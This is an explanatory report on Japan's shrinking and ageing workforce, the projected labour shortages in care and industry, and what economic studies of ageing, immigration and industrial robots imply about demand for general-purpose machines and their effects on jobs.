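# Japan's shrinking workforce and robots: what labour economics predicts for general-purpose machines in care and industry

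## Why is Japan short of workers, and what kinds of machine might replace them?

Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world and has long used robots in factories. Its working-age population, officially everyone aged 15 to 64, has been shrinking for three decades, and ministries and companies now present robots as one way to make up for the missing workers. Economists have studied for years whether ageing leads firms to automate and how automation affects jobs and pay. Their results are the main evidence for judging where newer machines, built to do many tasks instead of one, could take over work in Japan.

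### A smaller population and a larger workforce

Japan's working-age population peaked at 87.16 million in 1995, according to the Cabinet Office's 2023 white paper on ageing. The Cabinet Office's *Current State and Future of Ageing* reports that it had fallen 16 percent to 73.53 million by 1 October 2025. People aged 65 and over then made up 29.4 percent of a total population of 123.22 million. Under the official 2023 medium-variant projection, the working-age population will fall to 62.13 million in 2040 and 45.35 million in 2070, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Population Trends in Japan*.

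Japan's working-age population shrank by an average of about 450,000 people a year between 1995 and 2025, and the projection implies a decline of about 760,000 a year from 2025 to 2040. Japan now has two people of working age for each person over 65, and in 2040 it would have 1.6. Migration could change this substantially, but a recovery in births could not, because everyone who will be 15 or older in October 2040 is already alive.

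Employment, by contrast, rose from 64.02 million people in 2015 to 68.28 million in 2025, according to the Statistics Bureau's monthly household survey, the *Labour Force Survey (Basic Tabulation)*. Women account for 3.62 million of the 4.26 million increase. In December 2025, 76.0 percent of women aged 15 to 64 had a job, compared with 84.9 percent of men. Up to that month, the survey had shown 41 consecutive months of year-on-year growth. The latest figures, in the Statistics Bureau's *Statistics Mail News No. 1894* (2026), show 68.50 million people in work in July 2026, the same as a year earlier, and unemployment at 2.4 percent. One flat month does not show that growth has ended, but it is consistent with the limits described below.

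Older people are the second source of workers. The Cabinet Office's *Employment and Income* (2026) puts the number of workers aged 65 and over at 9.42 million in 2025, about one worker in seven, after 22 consecutive annual increases. The share of people aged 65 to 69 in work rose from 42.8 percent in 2016 to 54.5 percent in 2025, and the share of those aged 70 to 74 rose from 25.0 to 36.2 percent. The growth now depends on workers aged 75 and over. Their number rose by 550,000 between 2022 and 2025, while the number aged 70 to 74 fell by 320,000, as the large post-war birth cohorts passed 75.

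Foreign workers are the third and fastest-growing source. Employers must report each foreign national they hire, and the health ministry's *Summary of Notifications on the Employment of Foreign Workers* gives a total of 2,571,037 at the end of October 2025, up 11.7 percent in a year. The count leaves out the self-employed, diplomats and people with special permanent residence. Manufacturing employs 24.7 percent of the total, and the number in health and welfare grew by 25.6 percent. According to the ministry's overview of the same count, Vietnamese nationals are the largest group, with 605,906 workers, and about half a million foreign workers hold technical intern visas. The total rose by 268,000 over the year, which is more than half the rise in total employment that the Labour Force Survey recorded for 2025, although the two sources count people differently. These figures do not show whether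 foreign workers weaken firms' reasons to automate.

These groups overlap, since a 67-year-old Filipino care worker could belong to all three, so their increases do not add up to the total. Headcounts also overstate the extra labour. In 2024 employment reached a record without any significant increase in hours worked, according to Nippon.com's *Seniors and Women Boost Japan's Labor Force to Record High*. Part of the reason is that many women have non-regular jobs, meaning part-time or fixed-term ones. In December 2025, 52 percent of female employees did, compared with 22 percent of male employees.

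Employment among people aged 25 to 54, the core of Japan's workforce, fell from 40.75 million in 2021 to 40.07 million in 2025, according to OECD figures in *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, from the US statistical database FRED. Employers also have fewer people outside the workforce to recruit. In December 2025, 12.77 million people aged 15 to 64 were neither working nor looking for work, 450,000 fewer than a year before. Some of those 12.77 million are students or too ill to take a job.

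Most of the new jobs are in services. Nobuo Iizuka, in *Changing Employment Structure of Japan* (2026), finds that health and welfare gained 1.63 million workers between 2015 and 2025, including 960,000 in social insurance, welfare and care. Information and communications gained 930,000. Manufacturing stayed almost level, while construction lost 220,000 and agriculture 340,000. These changes are approximate, because Iizuka's ten-year total is slightly higher than the official table's, but they still show that employment has grown in care, where robots are much rarer than in factories.

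### What the shortage figures measure

Japan is short of workers today in the everyday sense that employers have more vacancies than applicants. Job centres had 1.22 openings per applicant in 2025, down from 1.61 in 2018, according to the ministry statistics printed with Iizuka's article. The labour market has therefore eased on this measure, but it remains very tight in care. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) puts the ratio for care jobs at about twice the national average.

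The figures cited most often in debates about robots are projections for 2040. The largest, a shortage of 11 million workers, comes from the Recruit Works Institute, the research arm of the staffing company Recruit. The institute simulates how much labour the economy will require and how much the population will supply, and the shortage is the difference. Companies that sell automation often cite this figure. Hitachi's president did so when presenting the group's robots in September 2026, according to News On Japan's *Hitachi Turns to AI to Ease Labor Shortages*.

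As a rough calculation, if 80.5 percent of people aged 15 to 64 continue to work, as in December 2025, the projected fall in their number removes about 9 million workers by 2040. If employers still want as much labour as they use now, that accounts for most of the 11 million. But employment rates can rise. Between 2020 and 2025 the working-age population fell by 1.56 million, which at constant employment rates would have reduced employment by more than a million. Employment instead rose by 1.18 million. Starting from the pandemic year 2020 exaggerates the rise, but employment in 2025 was also well above its 2019 level. Further increases will be harder to achieve because many of the women and older people who could take a job have now done so.

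The health ministry projects that care will be short of 570,000 workers by 2040. Eggleston and colleagues cite this figure alongside an older official warning of a gap of 380,000 by 2025. To calculate the 570,000 additional workers needed, the ministry estimates how many staff will be needed for the services that local governments expect to provide, then subtracts the number of care workers in 2022. The calculation includes no forecast of how many people will choose the job.

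Both projections assume certain wages and a certain level of productivity, so a change in wages could shrink the projected gaps. Suppose the care homes in a town want 100 workers at 1,000 yen an hour and 80 people apply, leaving a shortage of 20. At 1,250 yen, 90 people might apply, and the homes might want only 90 because each worker costs more. The shortage would end without anyone moving to the town or buying a machine, but partly because some residents would receive less care.

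Pay would rise this way in most industries, but it rises slowly in elder care because the government sets the prices that homes receive. It does so under long-term care insurance, the public scheme that has paid for elder care since 2000. Homes that cannot charge more have little money to raise wages. Eggleston and colleagues report that care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. Shortages can therefore last much longer in nursing homes than in restaurants.

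An employer with a vacancy buys a robot only if it can do the work and costs less than the wage that would attract a person. Otherwise the employer raises pay, reorganises the work, hires from abroad or serves fewer customers. A projected labour shortage is therefore not a forecast of demand for robots. Nor does one missing worker correspond to one robot, since a robot may do a tenth of a person's job or run for three shifts. The government's target of ten million AI robots is close to the projected shortage of 11 million workers, but neither number can be derived from the other.

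### Four kinds of machine

"Robot" covers several different machines in Japanese statistics and policy, and evidence about one of them may not apply to another.

An industrial robot, such as an arm that welds car bodies, is a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more axes, used in industrial automation. Official counts use this definition, which comes from the international standard ISO 8373. These robots are precise and reliable at a fixed task in a fixed setting. Japanese manufacturers held 66 percent of the world market for them in 2022, but only 12 percent of the larger market for service robots, according to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's briefing for the *AI Robotics Strategy Review Council* (2026).

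A care robot is a device that senses, decides and acts to help care workers or residents. The health ministry lists ten types, including lifting aids, mobility aids, toileting aids and monitoring systems. A bed sensor that alerts night staff when a frail resident is getting up is a care robot under this definition, although it lifts nothing and has no arm. A nursing home that "has robots" may therefore have only sensors of this kind.

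A general-purpose robot does many different tasks under the control of a learned AI model. The industry ministry describes these machines as autonomous robots on two legs, four legs or wheels that can adapt to varied uses and surroundings. The R1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, is one example. The ministry argues that such robots could spread development costs across different kinds of buyers. Makers of conventional robots develop hardware and software together for one job, which pays when a car plant orders hundreds. But a shop, a small factory and a nursing home each need something different and order only a few, so the development cost per robot is too high.

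These robots overlap with industrial ones. Hitachi's exhibition in September 2026 included robots that use AI to handle cables with the right amount of force and do wiring work. Such a robot still meets the industrial definition if it is an arm bolted to a production line, so the official counts do not measure how quickly learned control is spreading.

A software agent carries out multi-step work on a computer, such as reading suppliers' invoices, checking them against orders and scheduling the payments. The industry ministry's definition of a robot requires sensors, a control system and a drive system. A software agent has no body and therefore no drive system, so it is not a robot, even if its AI model resembles one that controls a humanoid.

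### What automation does to a firm's workforce

Economists can analyse all four machines with a task-based model, in which production is a set of tasks. Machines do the tasks they can do more cheaply than workers, and workers do the rest. A job consists of several tasks, and a machine usually takes over some of them.

Suppose a firm has ten tasks and ten workers on each. A worker costs 4 million yen a year, so the firm spends 400 million yen a year on its 100 workers. It then automates two tasks with machines that cost 10 million yen a year per task. The firm now needs 20 fewer workers to produce the same output. The displacement effect is this fall in labour demand when machines take over tasks that people did.

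Meanwhile, the firm's costs have fallen by 15 percent, from 400 to 340 million yen. If it lowers its price by the same proportion, customers buy more, and the firm needs more people for the eight tasks that remain manual. This rise in labour demand is called the scale effect. Its size depends on the price elasticity of sales, which is the percentage change in sales when the price changes by one percent. The table shows the arithmetic, ignoring the sign of the elasticity.

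| Elasticity of sales to price | Change in sales | Workers after automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 80 |
| 1 | +15% | 92 |
| 2 | +30% | 104 |

In general, if *s* is the share of labour that machines displace, *c* the proportional fall in cost and *e* the elasticity, employment changes by the factor (1 − *s*)(1 + *ec*). The firm's employment rises only if *ec* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*). In the example, this requires an elasticity above about 1.7.

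The formula implies that a machine only slightly cheaper than workers can be worse for them than one that is far cheaper. Suppose the machines had cost 38 million yen per task, barely less than the workers. Displacement would still be 20, but costs would fall by only 1 percent, and even with an elasticity of 2 the firm would employ about 82 people.

The scale effect is weaker if the firm keeps the saving as profit. The firm may also win its extra sales from rivals, who then cut their own staff, so a study of adopting firms alone would make robots look better for employment than they are. A nursing home cannot attract more residents by lowering its price, because the government sets the price, and the main type of home already fills about 97 percent of its places. Eggleston and colleagues argue that in theory care robots could raise or lower staffing, depending on the balance in each home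 between the tasks robots replace and the productivity they add. They also use the model to predict that services will automate later than manufacturing, and that physically straining tasks, such as moving a resident from bed to wheelchair, will be among the first to be automated.

In a labour shortage, automation can displace labour without putting anyone out of work. If the firm in the example wanted 100 workers but could find only 80, the two automated tasks may be the ones it could not staff. Labour demand then falls by the same 20, but nobody loses a job. Workers may still miss some pay rises that the firm would have had to offer to fill the vacancies, a real loss but much harder to see than a layoff.

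### Separating cause from correlation

Measuring these effects is difficult because firms choose whether to buy robots. A growing firm may buy robots and hire people in the same year, and a nursing home may buy them because its staff are leaving. Comparing buyers with non-buyers therefore mixes the robots' effect with the reasons for buying. Many studies address this with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only by changing robot adoption. Eggleston and colleagues use the subsidies that some of Japan's prefectures offered nursing homes for care robots from 2015, typically covering half the price, up to 100,000 yen per robot. Each prefecture planned in advance how many robots it would support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that homes in prefectures with generous plans own two more robots on average and employ one more care worker. If the plans affect staffing only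 through robots, each additional robot adds half a worker. The researchers support this assumption by showing that prefectures with and without subsidies looked alike beforehand, but no test can prove it. The subsidies came from a fund that prefectures could also spend on other improvements to care, and a prefecture that planned for many robots may have differed in what else it bought. The estimate also applies to homes that bought robots because of a subsidy, and homes that would have bought them at full price may have used them differently.

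## Does a shortage of workers make firms automate?

Countries that age faster have installed more industrial robots, and there is good evidence that ageing is part of the reason. But that evidence comes almost entirely from factories, and the main estimate excludes Japan. Studies of sudden changes in labour supply find that employers who lose workers buy machines quickly when a suitable one is already on the market, and otherwise tend to produce less.

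### Why scarce production workers favour machines

The most thorough study of this question, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Demographics and Automation* (2021), uses a task-based model with two groups of workers. Middle-aged workers, who here include young adults, do production tasks, which require physical effort and dexterity. Older workers do the service tasks that support production, such as office work. Real workers do not divide so neatly, but in US census data the ratio of blue-collar to white-collar and service jobs drops sharply from about age 50 or 55.

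A firm in this model automates a task only if someone has developed a machine for it and the machine is cheaper than a worker. Let *W* be the wage of a middle-aged worker, *A* the amount of the task a worker does compared with a machine, and *M* the yearly cost of the machine. The firm automates when *W*/*A* is greater than *M*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a welder costs 4.8 million yen a year and a machine that can replace one welder costs 5 million. The firm keeps the welder. If welders become scarce and their pay rises to 5.2 million, the firm buys the machine, even though the machine's price and performance haven't changed.

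As the workforce ages, production workers become scarcer and their wage, *W*, rises, so machines become worth buying in more industries. Higher wages also make it more profitable to develop new machines, so ageing should increase invention as well as purchases. The response should be strongest in industries that rely heavily on middle-aged workers and in those whose tasks are technically easy to automate.

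In the model, automation that saves a firm very little can lower the wages of production workers, because it displaces them without adding much output. But ageing cannot leave those wages lower than they started, because firms automate in response to rising wages and would lose their reason to do so if wages fell below their original level. Workers in a country that adopts robots developed elsewhere have no such protection. In MIT News' *Study: As a population gets older, automation accelerates*, Acemoglu suggests that this difference could explain why workers in Japan, Germany and South Korea have fared better than those in the United States. The comparison of countries below does not test that idea, since it concerns the causes of automation and not its effects on pay.

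### What the comparison of countries shows

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the link between ageing and robots in 60 countries. Their robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, which surveys suppliers. They calculated how many industrial robots each country added between 1993 and 2014 per thousand workers in manufacturing, mining, construction and utilities. They used 1990 worker numbers throughout, because otherwise a country whose factories cut jobs would appear to have gained robots.

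They measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. A country that had 40 older people per 100 younger ones in 1990 and expected 50 in 2025 would have an ageing figure of 10 percentage points. The measure includes a forecast because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm that bought one in 2014 had reason to think about the workforce of 2025.

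The main regression controls for each country's region, income, population, schooling and initial age structure. In it, 10 more points of ageing are associated with 0.073 more robots per thousand workers each year. Using past birth rates as an instrumental variable gives an estimate of 0.078, or 1.6 more robots per thousand workers over the 21 years. That total is large, since the average country added about 3 robots per thousand workers in that time, but it is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.6.

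Differences in ageing alone account for about 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption between countries. Germany's ratio of older to younger people was expected to rise by 51 points and the US ratio by 28. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that this difference explains about half of Germany's lead over the United States in adding robots.

The working-paper version, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Demographics and Automation* (2018), gave 0.9 more robots per thousand workers for 10 points of ageing and attributed close to 40 percent of the variation to ageing. It counted the younger group from age 26 instead of 21. The published effect is almost twice as large, although the share of variation explained is slightly smaller. The published effect also depends on the specification. It falls to about 1.2 robots with controls for the initial number of robots and the size of the manufacturing sector,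 and rises to 2.6 when countries with large manufacturing sectors get more weight. All these estimates are positive, but they are a weak basis for a precise forecast.

Ageing and robot use could also be correlated because robots affect who lives in a country. If automation destroys factory jobs, for example, young workers may emigrate and leave an older population behind. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used birth rates from 1950 to 1984 to predict how much each country would age. Those births largely determined the size of each age group decades later, and the robots of the 1990s did not influence them. The estimate hardly changes with this method, so migration is unlikely to explain the result.

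Countries where births fell sharply may also differ in lasting ways that favour robots, such as their industrial policy, and using birth rates does less to rule this out. The researchers therefore split the data at 2005 and tested whether each country added robots faster in the period when it aged faster. It did, but once they allowed for each country's own trend, the result fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. They also found that ageing between 1950 and 1990 does not predict robot adoption after 1993. It should have done so if ageing were only a marker for a certain type of country.

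Trade and patent records provide a check independent of the federation's robot counts. The table shows the effect of a 20-point increase in ageing, roughly the gap between Germany and the United States.

| Outcome | Countries | Japan included? | Effect of 20 more points of ageing | Variation explained by ageing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots added per thousand industrial workers, 1993–2014 | 60 | No | About 3 more | 35% |
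| Robot imports, relative to other intermediate goods, 1996–2015 | 129 | No | 64% higher | Over 20% |
| Robot exports, relative to other intermediate goods, 1996–2015 | 103 | Yes | About double | About 50% |
| US robotics patents, relative to other patents, 1990–2015 | 69 | Yes | 24% higher | 35% |

The percentages for trade and patents are changes in logarithms, which understate large increases, so the 64 percent increase reported for imports is actually a rise of about 90 percent.

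Ageing countries also import more numerically controlled machine tools and automatic welding machines, but not more manual machine tools, vending machines or computers. This pattern fits the theory well because the link is confined to equipment that replaces production workers. The link would be broader if older populations bought more machinery of every kind, or if elderly consumers wanted more automated services.

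### Which industries and workers respond

Comparisons between industries give the strongest support for the theory. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied yearly robot installations in 19 industries across 58 countries. A 10-point rise in their measure of ageing increases installations by 0.25 robots per thousand workers a year in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which rely heavily on middle-aged workers. In textiles, which rely on them much less, the increase is 0.05. Ageing also has a larger effect where robots can do more of the work. The increase is about 0.2 robots larger in metal products than in agriculture.

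These differences remain when the researchers compare only industries within the same country, so national enthusiasm for robots, or a subsidy open to every industry, would not be enough to explain them. Either would have to favour the industries the theory identifies, and favour them more in countries that are ageing faster.

Evidence from within the United States is weaker. No one had counted robots by local area, so Acemoglu and Restrepo recorded whether each of 722 commuting zones had a system integrator, a firm that installs and programs robots. When they use past birth rates as an instrument for ageing, 10 more points of ageing raise the chance of having an integrator by 6.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 20 percent. The simple correlation is only about a quarter as large, and it is slightly negative with no controls except region. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that people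 move between local areas much more than between countries. A town that loses its factories also loses its young workers, so it ages while giving integrators little reason to come. This could hide a true effect in the simple correlation, but the local result still depends almost entirely on the birth-rate instrument.

US data support the assumption that robots compete mainly with middle-aged workers. In areas more exposed to robots, employment and wages fell mainly among people aged 35 to 54. The effects were mild for those over 55, and there were none for those over 65.

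Automation could make up for some of the output that an ageing country loses. In 24 countries between 1995 and 2007, a 10-point increase in ageing raised output per worker by 16 percent more in highly automatable industries than in those with little scope for robots. Labour's share of income also fell more in the highly automatable industries. Across all industries, the estimated effect of ageing was a 1.9 percent fall in output per worker, with a margin of error wide enough to include a substantial gain or loss. Robots may therefore protect productivity in a car plant but not in the economy as a whole.

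### Fewer workers or older workers?

Japan's population is both shrinking and ageing, and economists disagree about which of the two drives automation. Abeliansky and Prettner (2021), in *Population Growth and Automation Density*, argue that slower population growth is enough. In their model, robots are perfect substitutes for workers, and savers divide their money between robots and conventional machines until both earn the same return. If *p* is the number of robots per person and *n* is population growth over a generation, robots per person in the next generation are

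*B*(1 + *p*)/(1 + *n*) − α,

where α is the share of income that goes to conventional machines and *B* is a constant that depends on α and the saving rate. A lower *n* makes the result larger. Part of the increase is simple arithmetic, because fewer people share the same capital. But with α at its usual value of about one third, robots per person rise by more than conventional machines per person, so savers are also shifting towards robots. In a version with skilled and unskilled workers, raising population growth from 0.9 to 1.0 percent a year lowers the next generation's robots per worker by about 2 percent.

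In the basic version of this model, slower population growth does not raise wages. Investors add robots until the ratio of conventional machines to workers and robots combined returns to its old level, and that ratio determines the wage. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, by contrast, a shortage raises the pay of production workers. Japan's slow wage growth does not rule out a labour shortage, because a shortage can lead to automation with little visible effect on pay if robots are readily available and can fully replace workers.

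Abeliansky and Prettner tested their prediction on 60 economies, including Japan, from 1993 to 2013, measuring robots per thousand inhabitants. When they compared each economy with itself over time, a 1 percent increase in population growth went with a 2 percent reduction in the growth of robot density. Both figures are relative changes, not percentage points. Because population growth can be negative, they shifted the growth rates before taking logarithms, which makes the effect hard to translate into a number of robots. A simple comparison that pools all the economies gives a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect. The main result holds when they drop Japan, Germany, South Korea, China and North America, and the journal version, Abeliansky and Prettner (2023), reports the same estimate.

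Acemoglu and Restrepo dispute the idea that firms automate because workers are scarce. They find no relationship between population change and robot adoption once they include their ageing measure. They also find that a smaller middle-aged population and a larger older population increase robot adoption by similar amounts. If only the number of available workers mattered, more older people should have reduced adoption. Their evidence is stronger for the long run, because it follows changes over two decades and separates the two age groups. But it does not fully refute Abeliansky and Prettner, whose result comes from shorter-term changes within countries.

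The two explanations make the same prediction for Japan as a whole, but they differ on the groups that have kept Japanese employment growing. A 68-year-old who stays in an office job adds to the headcount but doesn't ease the shortage of production workers. Women hold fewer blue-collar jobs than men in the US data, so by the same argument, more women in work should make production workers relatively scarcer and encourage automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no consistent evidence of this effect, which they call potentially puzzling. They had no instrument for women's employment, so they could have missed a real effect. The cross-country evidence therefore doesn't reliably show how the rise in women's employment in Japan has affected firms' decisions to automate.

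### What employers do when workers suddenly leave or arrive

Ageing is slow, and many other things change along with it, so cause and effect are easier to see when labour supply changes suddenly. One of the largest such changes occurred on 31 December 1964, when the US government ended an agreement that had brought in almost half a million Mexican farm workers, known as braceros, each year for seasonal work. The government hoped to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers.

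Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, used archive records to measure how much each state had relied on braceros, and compared wages and employment before and after the programme ended. In a state where braceros had made up 30 percent of seasonal farm labour, standard estimates imply that wages should have risen by about 12 percent if farmers had changed nothing else, or by about 3 percent if they had adjusted only the amount of conventional machinery they used. But wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers than elsewhere, and the data reject both predictions. Farms in those states did not hire more Americans either.

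Tomato growers show how this could happen. Harvesting machines that roughly doubled a worker's output had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers used them. When the braceros left, California's growers adopted the machines almost at once, while growers in Ohio, which the change did not affect, made no such shift. As long as some farms pick by hand and others by machine, a loss of workers can move land from hand picking to machine picking without changing how many workers each method needs per acre. An extra worker is then worth no more to a farmer than before, so wages stay the same.

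Farmers growing asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers, citrus or melons had no comparable machine to buy. Clemens and colleagues examined six of the main bracero crops for which farmers had to rely mostly on traditional methods. Output of five of them fell substantially and stayed lower, while tomato and cotton output dipped only briefly. The shortage of workers led to automation for some crops and smaller harvests for others, depending on whether the machine already existed.

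The evidence is against two things that could have distorted the comparison. Farmers do not appear to have replaced braceros with unauthorised migrants, since over 99.5 percent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico, and arrests at the border did not jump in the following years. It also does not seem that machines came first and farmers stopped defending the programme because they no longer needed it, since representatives of the states that relied most on braceros kept voting for it in Congress.

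Immigration into US cities is the opposite case, in which low-skilled labour became more plentiful. *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique* (Lewis, 2005) used two surveys, each of about 10,000 manufacturing plants, on 17 automation technologies such as robots and automated inspection. In cities where the supply of workers without a high-school diploma was 10 percentage points higher relative to other workers, a typical worker's plant used about 0.5 fewer of these technologies, against an average of six. Some plants stopped using technologies they already had. Immigrants may choose cities with suitable factory jobs, so Lewis also estimated the effect using the growth in low-skilled labour predicted by where earlier immigrants from the same parts of the world had settled. That estimate was, if anything, larger.

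The later published study, *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (Lewis, 2011), found that plants in areas with faster growth in low-skilled labour had initially planned to automate about as much as plants elsewhere, but then adopted significantly less machinery per unit of output. This makes it less likely that immigrants were moving to places where firms had never intended to automate.

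If Japanese factories respond as the American ones did, those that hire foreign workers will automate more slowly than they otherwise would. The effect may differ in size in Japan, because the US estimate concerns high-school dropouts in American cities around 1990. But the direction is plausible wherever foreign recruits do work that a machine could do. Japan's immigration and robot policies may therefore partly work against each other.

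Machines do not always replace the workers who are scarce. *People and Machines* (Lafortune, Tessada and Lewis, 2019) studied immigration into US counties between 1860 and 1930 and found that factory machinery in the early decades worked better alongside low-skilled workers than skilled ones. A shortage of low-skilled workers in 1870 could therefore have made machinery less worthwhile. Something similar could apply to a modern robot that needs a person to load parts or clear faults.

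### Where the evidence is weakest for Japan

The cross-country estimate is hard to apply to Japan because Japan is not in the sample. Acemoglu and Restrepo excluded it because the International Federation of Robotics counted some single-purpose machines in Japan as industrial robots until 2000, so the Japanese figures are not comparable over time. In 2014 Japan had 13.8 robots per thousand industrial workers, fewer than Germany's 17.1 or South Korea's 19.7, although its population was older than either country's. The number of robots in use in Japan also fell between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s, while the country aged rapidly. The change in counting may account for part of the fall, but Japan's record does not clearly confirm the international pattern.

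The fastest-ageing countries include the main makers of robots. Germany and Japan produced over 80 percent of the robots installed worldwide in 2017, and a factory near its supplier may find robots cheaper to install and maintain whatever the age of its workers. This could explain some of the link between ageing and robot adoption, but several checks reduce the concern. The link remains when Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for South Korea's influence and for the number of robots each country already had. The concern is more serious for exports and patents. Those estimates include Japan and give more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors, so a few big robot-making countries strongly influence the result.

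Rich countries resemble Japan more closely, but the comparison includes only 31 of them. Past birth rates also predict ageing less reliably in this group, with a test statistic of 7.8, below the minimum of 10 that economists usually want. Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated the analysis with a single, stronger predictor, the fall in birth rates between 1960 and 1980, and again found a positive effect. The direction of the effect in rich countries is therefore fairly secure, but its size is much less certain.

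The estimates also show little about firms that respond to a shortage by shrinking or closing. A factory that closes buys no robots, so the estimated effect of ageing combines some firms' purchases with other firms' closures. Two countries could add the same number of robots per thousand workers even if one lost far more production than the other. Japanese employers who cannot find a suitable machine are in the same position as the strawberry growers, and the number of robots elsewhere in the economy does not measure what these employers have stopped producing.

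Elder care fits the theory least well. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, older workers do the service tasks, so ageing makes service labour cheaper and gives firms no reason to automate it. But lifting a resident out of bed is heavy manual work, closer to the model's production tasks, and the model leaves out the extra care that an ageing population needs. Both differences should give nursing homes more reason to automate. However, the government sets their prices, and the resulting fixed income limits what they can spend on robots as well as on wages.

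## What did industrial robots do to jobs and wages in Japan?

Most studies of Japan find that industrial robots did not reduce overall employment, and the best known finds that they raised it. The comparable study of the United States finds that they reduced it. In Japan, robots did reduce the share of workers in routine factory jobs, and the evidence that they created jobs overall is weaker than the headline figures make it appear.

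### The boom of the 1980s and the long plateau

Japanese industry adopted robots at least ten years before any other country's. Kawasaki began making them in 1969 with technology licensed from the American company Unimation, and factories bought them in large numbers from the late 1970s. *Automation and the Disappearance of Routine Work in Japan* (Kikuchi, Fujiwara and Shirota, 2023) uses sales records from the Japan Robot Association, the robot makers' trade body, to calculate that Japan had 2 robots per thousand manufacturing workers in 1982 and nearly 12 in 1997. The figure fell slightly after that.

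Japanese buyers' annual spending on robots fell much more, by 47 percent between 1988–1992 and 2013–2017, according to sales figures that Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) compiled from the same records for *Robots and Employment*. Lower prices account for some of this fall. Robot makers' exports, meanwhile, grew rapidly from about 1990.

The counting method may exaggerate the decline in robot numbers. Statisticians usually assume that a robot works for 12 years and then stops, so machines from the boom drop out of the count even if factories still use them. But Kikuchi and colleagues subtract 12 percent of the stock each year, and they still find a plateau.

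Adachi and colleagues attribute the plateau to the decline of manufacturing and to firms not replacing worn-out robots. Japanese firms were investing less in equipment of all kinds because the returns were low.

Ageing can explain only part of this history. Robot use rose sixfold while the working-age population was still growing or near its 1995 peak, and it stagnated once that population began to shrink. Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of countries could still be right, since a younger Japan might have bought even fewer robots after 1997. But Japan's experience suggests that weak returns on investment can cancel out the incentive to automate when workers are scarce.

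Deng, Fujio and colleagues (2023) found in *Labor shortage and early robotization in Japan* that industries short of unskilled factory workers between 1978 and 1991 went on to adopt more robots. Industries short of skilled factory workers adopted fewer, possibly because skilled people had to work alongside the robots.

### How robot prices help to identify cause and effect

*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024, *Journal of Labor Economics*) uses changes in robot prices to separate the effect of robots on employment from that of growing sales. If robots become cheaper because the technology has improved, any later change in employment is more likely to come from robots than from strong sales.

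The robot association's records give the number and value of robots sold to each industry for each application, such as welding or assembly, from 1978 to 2017. Dividing value by number gives an average price. Welding robots became steadily cheaper, while the price of assembly robots fell less.

Changes in robot prices affected industries differently because they bought different kinds of robots. In 1978–1982, makers of cars and other transport equipment spent 46 percent of their robot budgets on welding robots and 7 percent on assembly robots. Makers of electrical machinery spent 3 percent on welding robots and 76 percent on assembly robots. In a hypothetical example, if welding robots became 30 percent cheaper, assembly robots became 10 percent cheaper and other robots stayed the same price, a price index weighted by these budgets would fall 16 percent for transport-equipment makers and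 9 percent for electrical-machinery makers. The researchers kept the weights fixed at their early values so that later purchasing decisions could not affect the index.

They derived their labour-demand equation from a task-based model. With all changes in percent, it is approximately

Δ*L* = Δ*A* + (σ − ε)Δ*P* + changes common to all industries.

*L* is an industry's employment, and *A* is the amount of its work that remains for people after displacement. *P* is the industry's unit cost, and ε is the price elasticity of its sales. σ measures how readily the industry shifts from other tasks to one that has become relatively cheap. Lower costs raise labour demand only if ε is greater than σ.

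Suppose robots reduce both *A* and *P* by 10 percent, and σ is 0.5. If ε is 2, employment rises by 5 percent (−10 + 15). If ε is 1, it falls by 5 percent (−10 + 5).

No one has measured *A* directly, so the researchers estimated the relationship between robot prices and employment, which combines all these effects. They used data from 13 industries in eight five-year periods, and allowed for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry at once. They also controlled for workers' age, sex and education, trade and offshoring, and investment in other technology.

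### The estimated effect on jobs

A 1 percent fall in robot prices increased the number of robots by 1.54 percent and employment by 0.44 percent. These figures imply that a 1 percent increase in robots raised employment by 0.28 percent. Employment also rose among women, high-school and university graduates, and younger and older workers.

Output also rose, as the scale effect requires. A 1 percent fall in robot prices increased an industry's real output by 0.62 percent. The same fall reduced the industry's product prices by 0.26 percent when the researchers excluded electrical machinery, but they found no clear reduction when they included it. They argue that electrical goods became much cheaper for reasons unrelated to robots.

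Robots account for too small a share of costs for their price alone to explain the gain in jobs. If they made up 1 percent of an industry's costs, a 1 percent fall in their price would cut total costs by only 0.01 percent. For employment to rise by 0.44 percent, ε would have to exceed σ by 44, which is implausible. Adachi and colleagues therefore assume that robots also became able to do more tasks as they became cheaper. Their estimate combines the effects of lower prices and better technology, so a subsidy that only lowered the price would probably raise employment much less.

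The comparison of industries also can't show whether total employment in Japan rose. It removes changes common to all industries, so it would show a gain even if workers had simply moved from industries where robots remained expensive to industries where robots became cheap.

The researchers then compared commuting zones, to match the US research. In their detailed results, one more robot per thousand workers raised local employment by an estimated 1.9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 3.8 percent; their introduction gives the increase as 2.2 percent. The comparable US estimate, from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), is a fall of about 1.6 percent. In Japan the gain was concentrated in manufacturing, where employment rose by 5.9 percent. The estimate for other sectors was too imprecise to show a gain or a loss.

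However, the local population also rose, by about 1.8 percent, so the share of people with a job hardly changed. In a 2021 column for the research institute RIETI, the researchers suggest that robots may have kept workers from leaving for other regions. This would have helped the regions that kept workers, but other regions would have gained fewer.

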